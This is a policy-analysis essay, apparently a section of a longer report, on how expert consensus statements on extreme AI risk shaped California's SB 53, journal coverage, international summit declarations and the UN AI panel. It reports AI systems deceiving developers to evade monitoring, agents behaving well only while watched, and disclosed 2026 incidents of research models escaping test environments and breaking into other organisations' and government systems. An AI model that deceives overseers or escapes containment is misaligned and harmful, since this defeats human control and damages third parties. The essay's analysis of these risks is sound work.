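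Their eight principles follow from this approach, which they call "trust but verify". They recommend that developers publish more about their models and how they test them. Employees who report dangers should have legal protection, and outside evaluators should be able to examine models without fear of being sued. Governments should collect reports of harm from released models, much as they do for medicines. Rules should have clear thresholds for which companies they cover, and governments should revise these as AI changes. The authors do not support any particular bill.

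Cuéllar's part in this shows how much a document's wording depends on its purpose. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's request, he also signed the Venice statement, which says "experts agree" that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is likely in the coming decades. Nine months later, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that expert opinion varies even on whether anyone can build such AI. Cuéllar may have believed throughout that it was likely, but then the Venice statement should have attributed this view to its signatories, not to experts in general.

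### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it at first mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies and lacked the reporting requirements some supporters had hoped for. The bill gained those requirements after the working group's draft appeared. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and calls it much narrower than SB 1047.

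The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) emphasized the authors' standing in June, when it presented the report as the work of "world-leading AI academics and experts". When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, his office described the report as resting on "an empirical, science-based analysis" of the models and their risks. That description is generous, since the report relies heavily on policy analysis and historical cases and refers to the "immaturity of the scientific foundations of modern AI".

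The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) praises the working group's "sound principles" and repeats several of them almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key tools for transparency, but the law's version of this principle omits third-party evaluations. The largest developers must explain their approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how much any were involved, but these provisions don't oblige them to hire one.

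The law also sets numerical thresholds for severe harm, which the report describes in general terms. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must involve an AI model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A bad train crash can cause 50 casualties, so a legislator could vote for this law without having any opinion on human extinction.

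Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Each company writes its own plan, so it could set a lenient standard and still comply. State officials must review the definitions every year, as the report's principle on thresholds suggests.

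It is hard to tell how much the academics changed the outcome. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the working group, and the order of events is consistent with the report having strengthened the bill. But legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily. Newsom had also just vetoed a stricter bill and chosen the people who would advise on its replacement. The report probably did more to make a moderate law acceptable to both sides than to persuade anyone that AI was dangerous.

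### A danger, a research agenda or a policy principle

The three groups asked for quite different kinds of agreement.

| | What participants had to accept | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues | AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments should act together to prevent it | how likely the catastrophe is |
| Singapore Consensus | certain questions about AI safety deserve research | how large the risks are, who should pay, what the law should require |
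| California report | a government can act before harm occurs, starting with transparency | how likely extreme harm is, whether a particular bill is good |

Only the International Dialogues on AI Safety required people to agree on a danger first, and each of the first four meetings gathered at most about 30 names. The Singapore Consensus could gather over 100 contributors because contributing to a research agenda commits people to very little. The California report had only 23 contributors, but the governor was waiting for their advice and the legislature had a bill to amend, which mattered more than the number of names.

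The same worry can also lead to very different demands. The Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to be able to deceive its developer about whether it might cross a red line. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to tell the state when a model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Beijing signatories' rule would prevent more harm if anyone could enforce it. California's is much weaker, but companies can comply with it today, and their reports would help show whether the stricter rule is necessary.

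## How did scientific journals respond?

The two leading general science journals, *Science* and *Nature*, treated extreme AI risk differently. *Science* published the paper by Bengio and his 24 co-authors as a policy article, which means its editors thought the argument worth reading, but not necessarily correct. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, though they later softened their position. The International AI Safety Reports did not go through journal review.

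### What *Science* certified

The paper ran in the Policy Forum, a section of *Science* for articles on what research means for policy. *Science* treats these articles as commentary, and its editors can choose whether to send them to outside reviewers. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts studied all 220 articles that the section ran from 2011 to 2015. Their paper, *Engaging policy in science writing*, quotes the section's instructions to authors: "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged."

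The paper by Bengio and colleagues did get outside review, since Kahneman approved a manuscript that had already been through it. Oxford's online archive also marks the paper as peer reviewed, but its entry gives 9 September 2023 as the date *Science* accepted it. That date can hardly be right, because the paper cites research from 2024.

Reviewing a policy argument differs from reviewing an experiment. If a team reports that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, a reviewer can ask how many mice there were and whether the untreated group was comparable, and another laboratory can repeat the work. *Science* also requires researchers to share the data and code behind their research articles. According to Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, the journal has worked with the firm DataSeer to check that they do.

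A policy argument usually has no data or code of its own. A reviewer of the *Science* paper could look up Alphabet's cash reserves or check that a cited study supports the claim, but could not check whether a third of research budgets is the right share for safety, or whether a system that escaped human control would cause mass death. On such points, a reviewer can only judge whether the reasoning is sensible and whether the paper is fair to people who disagree.

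Reviewers of research also ask whether a finding is new, and little in the preprint was. In October 2023 TIME reported that its recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. This is hardly a fault in a consensus paper, but it means that the main news was who had signed. That made the paper easy to mistake for an open letter, and TIME had to correct its story to explain that it was not one.

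Publication still gave the paper some credibility, because editors who had no part in writing it could have rejected it. Ruhl and colleagues also describe the Policy Forum as a respected place where scientists can enter policy debates without seeming to compromise their standards. This was useful to scientists who wanted governments to be ready to halt AI development.

The *Science* paper's authors had less policy expertise than is usual for an article so engaged with policy. Ruhl and colleagues rate an article as highly engaged with policy if it takes a clear position, names who should act and specifies what they should do. Just under 27% of their sample met this standard, and the *Science* paper would too. In the articles that met it, 39% of author affiliations were with law or policy organisations, but only about four of the 25 *Science* authors (16%) came from such fields.

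### What 232 citations mean

The paper by Bengio and colleagues has 232 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where two of its authors work. That is a lot for an article of this kind. In the study by Ruhl and colleagues, articles highly engaged with policy averaged just over 100 citations, while those that took no position averaged more than 250. Those articles were also older and had had several years to collect citations. The field probably explains part of the difference, because AI researchers publish an enormous amount and a well-known AI paper collects citations quickly.

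*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is a closer comparison. *Science* published it about six weeks before the paper on extreme risks, on much the same subject, and Bengio, Russell and Hadfield co-wrote both. The Hebrew University lists 32 citations for it, about a seventh as many as for the later paper. So neither the journal nor Bengio's name can explain most of the later paper's citations. That paper had more famous authors, a preprint that had circulated for seven months, and a launch timed for the Seoul summit. It is also broader, which makes it convenient to cite for claims such as "experts have warned of extreme risks from AI".

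The paper is sound evidence that its 25 authors are worried, and a sound source to cite for its proposals, such as automatic triggers. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because it reports no new experiment, and a careful writer would cite the underlying studies instead. The total of 232 citations doesn't distinguish between these uses, and it includes any citations by critics who reject the paper.

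Citations also do not measure influence on governments. Ruhl and colleagues found that Policy Forum articles averaged less than one citation each in law journals, and warn that academic citations are a poor guide to a paper's influence outside universities.

### *Science* printed several views

*Science* published more than one view on extreme risk. In July 2023 it ran an editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, by two outside scholars, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who later became a Senior Adviser to Bengio's report. Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought governments and companies were setting research priorities too narrowly, and argued that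 only a "sociotechnical approach", which studies the people and institutions around AI as well as the software, could limit "current and potential dangers".

Lazar and Nelson didn't dismiss future dangers, but they objected to treating them as a purely technical problem. The *Science* paper partly answers this objection by devoting much of its space to governance, but it was written mostly by computer scientists.

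In April 2024 *Science* published a far more drastic proposal about long-term planning agents, AI systems that work out which series of actions will best achieve a goal over a long period. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might interfere with its plan. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, since the agent has reason to behave well while people are watching. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build" such agents once they are capable enough, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

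Six weeks later, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which made the milder demand that governments be ready to license development. The change may reflect a compromise with the paper's 22 other authors rather than a change of mind. *Science* published both the proposed ban and the licensing proposal that spring, which suggests that publication there is not an endorsement of a policy.

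By 2026 *Science* was publishing articles about real containment failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies for reporting the incidents but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

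These incidents are better evidence for part of the *Science* paper's argument than any available in 2024. A model that breaks out of a test is still far from one that nobody can stop, but the incidents strengthen the case for giving outside auditors access to models during development. They also expose a problem for journals, because reviewers can't check an experiment when the company that ran it keeps the model and records private.

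In his first editorial of 2026, Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote about the more immediate concern of how scientists and journals should use AI and resist "AI slop", or poor machine-made work. According to Phelan, Thorp expected AI to let scientists do more if they "pick the right ways to use it".

### *Nature* changed its tone

*Nature* took the fear of superhuman AI seriously well before the current debate. In 2016, a Washington think tank gave a mock "Luddite award" to a group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. *Nature*'s editors responded by defending "legitimate concerns" about AI (BioEdge, *Artificial concerns?*).

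Seven years later, Nature's editors were much less sympathetic. In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, they argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that the idea of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The two positions can be reconciled, because in 2016 the editors were defending a minority from ridicule, and by 2023 they thought the same worry was crowding out others.

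Neither of the 2023 objections is evidence about whether the risk is real, since a warning can benefit a company and still be correct. The claim about regulation also looks doubtful in hindsight. The *Science* paper called for strict rules out of concern about a catastrophe, and California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk. The complaint about executives applies more to the extinction statement, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed, than to the *Science* paper, most of whose authors worked at universities.

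Price and Connelly (2023) soon replied to the editorial with *Nature and the Machines*, objecting that people can worry about present and future risks at the same time, and that *Nature*'s editors had no body of expertise to justify dismissing the warnings. At the time, Matthew Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Huw Price had been its academic director, so both had a professional stake in the subject.

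Price and Connelly base their argument on how much harm different mistakes would do. Hospitals test many healthy people who have mild chest pain, because sending home somebody with a serious heart problem is much worse than giving an unnecessary test. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for its booster rockets, warned that the cold made flying too dangerous. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. AI has no established institution to weigh such warnings. Until it has one, Price and Connelly think the responsibility falls partly on influential bodies such as *Nature*, and they call the journal's talk of "fearmongering narratives" irresponsible.

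Price and Connelly are right that an editorial can't settle whether AI might cause extinction. But the comparison with Challenger is weakest on the most important point, as they partly admit. Thiokol's engineers were warning about a part they had designed and a launch the next day, while nobody had yet built the kind of AI that Price and Connelly had in mind.

Price and Connelly also suggest a very crude upper limit of about one in 10 million for the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, roughly the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights. Such a limit would be hard to apply. For the shuttle, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. People inside one agency differed by a factor of 1,000 about a rocket that had already flown many times, so nobody could show that an unprecedented AI system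 met a limit of one in 10 million.

That August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the danger of a catastrophe was no reason to stop discussing present harms. Jan Brauner later became a corresponding author of the *Science* paper, whose preprint made the same point. The journal version omits that passage, so it lacks the reply to *Nature*'s complaint.

In December 2024, *Nature*'s editors discussed how companies should develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. According to Academica's *Academia must be involved in development of AGI*, they wanted companies to work with universities so that AI's "risks are mitigated as much as possible". Their examples of useful research included work at the Université de Montréal, where Bengio is a professor. Their call for more research on future AI was a change of emphasis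 from eighteen months earlier, when they had wanted less talk about it. However, a person can want to reduce the risks of human-level AI without believing that it could cause extinction.

*Nature Medicine*, a sister journal of *Nature*, published an article on the UN Panel in 2026. AI Today's *An international and independent scientific foundation for AI governance* summarises it as a case for independent oversight and evidence-based assessment, particularly in health. Supporting a panel is much easier than endorsing a finding about extreme risk. One article in a specialist journal is also little evidence of what *Nature*'s editors think.

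### Critics and formal replies

Academic critics of AI doom often object to the whole subject rather than to a particular paper. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* presents the work of ethicists who think that technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" are monopolising the debate with distant disasters. A reader could agree with them completely and still want outside auditors to inspect new models. A reply to the *Science* paper would have to identify the step in its argument that fails, such as the inference from an unintended goal to a dangerous one.

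Even a complete absence of such replies would be weak evidence of what scientists think. Researchers who suspect an error in an experiment can repeat it and get some credit for a different result, but they have much less to gain from answering an opinion article, especially one so heavily hedged. Many critics had also made their case in 2023 and had no reason to repeat it for each new document. Silence would be slightly better evidence that the paper's facts are right, because critics would have more reason to point out a glaring factual error by three Turing Award winners.

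### Reports without a journal

The British government publishes the International AI Safety Reports. On 24 February, three weeks after the 2026 report's launch, Bengio and colleagues also posted it on arXiv, where researchers share papers without journal review. It therefore appears in literature searches alongside ordinary research papers, although no journal editor accepted it.

Far more people probably read the 2026 report before publication than read the *Science* paper. Government nominees, companies and civil society groups commented on the report, whereas a journal typically asks two or three people to review an article. A wide range of reviewers is useful for a long survey of many fields, because a virologist will notice mistakes that a computer scientist misses.

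But the report's reviewers advised a team whose own Chair made the final decisions, whereas a journal's reviewers advise an editor who can refuse to publish. An independent editor might have asked the team to reconcile the 2026 report's two conflicting projections of computing power.

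## How did governments respond to the reports?

Governments praised the International AI Safety Report more at its launches than in the declarations they later signed. In Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to use it to guide their policies. The declarations from Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026 do not mention it, and the United States refused to back the 2026 report. Praise for the reports is much easier to find than decisions they changed.

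### Seoul, May 2024

The British government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. In the press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, predicted that the report would play "a substantial role" in the discussions. The release also quotes Bengio and 13 other experts, most of whom praise the report highly. All 13 had worked on the report as writers, Senior Advisers or panel members, so their comments don't show how outsiders received it.

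Bengio presented the report in Seoul, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. On the first day of the Seoul summit, the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, made the strongest official promise that any edition of the report has received. They said in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) that they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Because of the words "where appropriate", a government could ignore every finding in the report without breaking this promise.

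Ministers from 27 countries and the EU responded less warmly the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "note" the interim report, a verb diplomats use to acknowledge a document without necessarily agreeing with it. They also resolve to work together on future reports about AI risk.

The ministers' statement covers some of the same dangers as the interim report. It says AI could pose severe risks by helping terrorists get chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. But the ministers don't attribute this to Bengio, who had written that AI presented no clear current threat in biology, and officials had probably negotiated most of the statement's wording before 17 May. The overlap more likely arose because both documents drew on the debate that began at Bletchley Park.

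### Paris, February 2025

France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning adoption of AI.

Bengio presented the 2025 report to the press a few days earlier. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) reports that he called for heavier international regulation and said that without government intervention, "I don't know how we're going to get through this". He was entitled to say so, but a drawback of having a Chair who also campaigns is that a minister who dislikes regulation could easily take the report and the appeal for a single message.

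At the summit, the organisers relegated discussion of the report to "a back room", according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the AI safety community and later commented on drafts of the 2026 report, so he had reason to be disappointed. But RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* also says the summit sidelined the report's scientists, and describes banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bengio did present the report on the second day, at a conference that the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised with Microsoft and two other partners.

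The final statement, which 58 countries signed, leaves out the report. Ali Knott, an AI researcher in New Zealand, complains in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the text "doesn't even mention" it. A version that governments circulated three days before the summit, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had already left it out. That version names science as one of the summit's three main principles and supports a UN scientific panel that did not yet exist. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to develop proposals before Paris on the point at which AI risks become severe, but the statement contains none.

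Leaving out the report was more likely a French choice, or an oversight, than an American demand. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times story that American officials had insisted on a text without existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. But the circulated version refers to both the environment and the UN, so the organisers weren't simply following American wishes. The United States refused to sign the statement. So did Britain, which complained that it didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

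### Delhi, February 2026

The 2026 report came out 16 days before the leaders' meeting in Delhi. The British minister who introduced it wrote that the summit would "showcase" it. Bengio presented its findings at the summit's research symposium, according to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the final declaration. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), commends or takes note of more than half a dozen voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks but does not mention the report. Its paragraph on security, a subject the report had just covered in some 150 pages, recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

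As in Paris, the report was left out early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from 10 February, does not mention it. Similarly, Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, found no overt mention of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks in the companies' separate commitments at the summit.

The hosts' priorities explain the response better than the makeup of the report's advisory panel does. Brookings (2026) describes the summit as a turn away from "AI safety" and towards the spread of AI and economic development. France and India both wanted to attract investment, and a long review of what might go wrong did little to help with that. More than 60 of the 90 countries had nobody on the panel and so had little reason to endorse the report, but taking note of a document requires little effort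 from a government, as the list of playbooks shows.

### What ministers wrote in the forewords

The ministers who wrote forewords supported the same project for rather different reasons.

| Edition | Minister | What the minister stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | Michelle Donelan, Britain | cooperation and research to close gaps in knowledge |
| Interim report | Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea | ways of reducing risk that suit rich and developing countries |
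| 2025 report | Clara Chappaz, France, and Peter Kyle, Britain, jointly | economic growth and better public services, with safety as a condition for trust |
| 2026 report | Kanishka Narayan, Britain | trust, adoption and prosperity |
| 2026 report | Ashwini Vaishnaw, India | inclusion and fair access to computing power and data |

Of the six, only Lee mentions AI systems "exceeding human control", although the British government had created the project because of such fears. The British emphasis also changed. Donelan, a Conservative, called AI one of humanity's greatest challenges in 2024. A year later Kyle, from the new Labour government, joined Chappaz in calling it "the defining opportunity of our generation". By 2026 Narayan was presenting the report mainly as a way to build confidence in AI so that more people would use it.

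Chappaz and Kyle conclude in their foreword that "safety brings trust!" Less than two weeks after its publication, Chappaz's government hosted the summit that sidelined the report. She may have meant what she wrote, since a minister for AI doesn't control a president's summit, but the foreword was a poor guide to how France would treat the report.

Vaishnaw's foreword is the most specific about managing risk. He highlights model tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, and calls existing risk management frameworks "still immature". That comes closer to accepting a finding than anything in the British forewords. He also writes that the report reviews the concentration of power, and he argues for fair access to computing power and data. But Bengio and colleagues had dropped the sections closest to both subjects, so India's minister was stressing topics that were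 largely missing from the new edition.

### The American refusal

Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the advisory panel for the interim and 2025 reports. The department still had a member on the panel in July 2025, six months into Donald Trump's second term. The 2026 report doesn't list the United States.

When the report came out, Bengio said in an interview that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department didn't respond to a request for comment, and nobody has published the US feedback.

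Backing the report never committed a government to its findings, so it isn't obvious what there was to sign. In practice, the American government probably refused to be listed among the supporting countries. Readers could easily miss the change to the list, because the 2026 report refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", and the total is over 30 only if the organisations are counted.

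One of two likely explanations is that American officials objected to something in the report. They had read drafts and given feedback, which they might not have done if the government had simply lost interest. The administration's stated views also conflict with the report's emphasis. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said he was "not here to talk about AI safety".

Second, the United States was withdrawing from international bodies in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, the month before the report came out, and it voted against the UN Panel. Perrigo reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios said at the Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

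Withdrawal fits the evidence better. A government that objected to a particular passage could have asked the Chair to record its disagreement, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024, though it is unclear whether that right still applied. The administration also doesn't seem to deny the risks, since four months later it ordered a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities.

But the withdrawal was selective. The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration about two weeks after the report's launch, which Brookings reads as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding. An American official also spoke at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July and emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to another Brookings article. American officials were thus willing to join other governments in promoting the use of AI, but not in endorsing a review of its dangers.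 The report is also non-binding, so they probably objected to its subject as well as its international backing.

The refusal made little difference to who worked on the report. At least ten of the writers worked at American universities or think tanks, and the leading American AI companies still reviewed it. The refusal matters more for how the report is used, because the United States has the most power over the companies that build the leading models. Any official in Washington who cites the report is now citing a document their own government declined to support.

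### From praise to use

A government may cite a report that did not change its decision, since officials often look for a respectable source after they have decided what to do. Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after the report appeared, or an official's explanation of which finding changed their mind. California's SB 53 comes fairly close to this standard, but it drew on a different group's report.

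The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so it could influence governments only through the facts it presents. For example, a ministry might read that models can recognise when someone is testing them, and therefore require companies to keep monitoring models after release. There might be no record that the report influenced that decision.

Much of the apparent evidence that governments used the report consists of encouragement to use it. In the 2024 British press release, Australia's nominee commended the report to policymakers, and Ukraine's called it a solid foundation for national strategies. Vaishnaw likewise wrote that the 2026 report was intended to help people "shape national strategies", but none of the three named a strategy that the report had shaped.

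China's nominee, Yi Zeng, said in the same press release that the interim report had incorporated his major suggestions, which is evidence that a nominee influenced the report. In 2026, the state-owned China Daily highlighted the report's description of China's AI safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. A government can get useful publicity from a mention in an international scientific report without changing anything it does.

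It is also hard to tell whether the report influenced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, because Bengio helped draft the code too. If a passage in the code resembles the report, he may have brought the idea to both. A shared idea, or even a citation, would therefore be weak evidence that the report itself had persuaded anyone.

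In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called in November for wide-ranging changes to AI law, including legal powers to examine models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to halt deployment. These are close to the demands of Bengio's *Science* paper, but the committee could have reached the same conclusions without it. The report's opening chapter bases its warnings about AI mainly on the committee's own witnesses and on the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency. It also cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

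Twelve days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham of Britain, which commissioned the report, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt it during Britain's presidency in 2027. No other head of government has come as close to making loss of control, one of the report's three most extreme risks, the centre of a diplomatic campaign.

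The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), doesn't mention the report. It credits Burnham's conversations "over recent days" with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend. He also cited a recent attack on Britain's welfare ministry and said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

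Burnham also asked the AI Security Institute (2026) to publish its letter briefing him. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This closely matches the finding by Bengio and colleagues that techniques for managing risk are improving but insufficient. The institute provides most of the secretariat for their report, so its staff know the report well and may have drawn on it. But they also test the newest models themselves and could have reached the same view from their own results.

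By then the 2026 report was almost ten months old, and the models it described were well out of date. When a prime minister needed advice within days, he asked the people who run the AI companies and an institute with its own researchers.

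## What has the United Nations panel on AI added?

The UN Panel gave every member state a vote on who should assess AI, and it brought in scientists from regions that the *Science* paper had left out. It has added less to the evidence on extreme risk. Its preliminary report of July 2026 took several of its main safety findings from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also led. A September brief on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems was more original and more disputed.

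### How the UN filled 40 seats

The General Assembly created the UN Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the idea came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that member states adopted in 2024, and from an advisory body to the Secretary-General. Under the resolution, the panel's 40 members are to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may issue shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

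Governments supported the resolution for different reasons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted poorer countries to get help building their own AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the experts' scientific independence. The panel's members have since tried to serve both aims, which partly explains why their first report covers so many topics.

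Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* that the UN considered more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries for the panel's 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a single list of 40 names. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and 117 countries voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't record a vote, so only about 61% of the membership voted in favour.

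The American delegate called the UN Panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. But the UN Panel has no power to regulate, and the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote less than six months earlier. Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China that developing countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI, and regretted the call for a vote.

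Ukraine's complaint was narrower. Its delegate supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. He said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine couldn't oppose one name without opposing the other 39.

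The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. This differs substantially from the *Science* paper and makes the panel's findings harder to dismiss as the worries of a few rich countries, provided that these members had real influence on the text.

### The rules Britain asked for

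After the vote, Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. They don't appear to have published any such rules by early December 2026. In the preliminary report, the United Nations describes a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but doesn't explain how the members approved chapters or handled objections.

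The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the gap to the founding resolution. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text that doesn't explain how to set the rules of procedure. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of all member states that decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Without a plenary, the AI panel has less government oversight, but nobody is clearly responsible for writing its rules except the experts who would be bound by them.

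Staff roles are only partly clear. Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the preliminary report, and according to a note, they answer to the UN Panel on matters of substance. The same page lists nine "rapporteurs" from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union without describing what they did. They may only have taken notes, but their role matters because a rapporteur who summarises an argument among experts can influence the draft.

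The preliminary report calls Bengio and Maria Ressa the UN Panel's "elected Co-Chairs", so the members chose them, but it gives no vote count and names no other candidates. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Election by experts from 37 countries gives Bengio a better mandate than he had in 2023, when the British government commissioned him to lead its report. His powers are less clear. The British rules gave him final say over the text, whereas the preliminary report says only that the co-chairs "facilitated" the work.

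### Seven subjects in four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page summarises the document's central warning as safeguards failing to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The members divide their findings into seven domains:

- how AI works and where it is heading;
- its use in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security and the environment;
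- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- governance and reliability.

Much of what the panel added covers subjects that Bengio and his writers dropped from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. One is the gap between countries that build AI and those that don't. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

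The most useful passages describe problems that a minister in a poorer country might face. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, but the screening prevented blindness only because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but worse when tested later. A tutoring system that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

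The report shows signs of having been written quickly. Its executive summary claims that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new", while the chapter on the economy says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The summary has the wrong year and leaves out the country. This doesn't affect any conclusion, but ministers are more likely to read the summary than the chapter.

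The members also come close to prescribing policy, which their mandate forbids. They write that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help" poorer countries. They call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. These suggestions are mild, but two of them would give the UN a bigger role, and the Secretary-General had picked the panel's members.

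Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* also criticises the fund on its merits. It agrees with the members that a country can gain access to AI while losing control over it, but argues that a country that pays for its own data centres may still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. This is a good argument against treating money as the whole solution, although a country with no computing power has even less control.

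### How the members treat catastrophe

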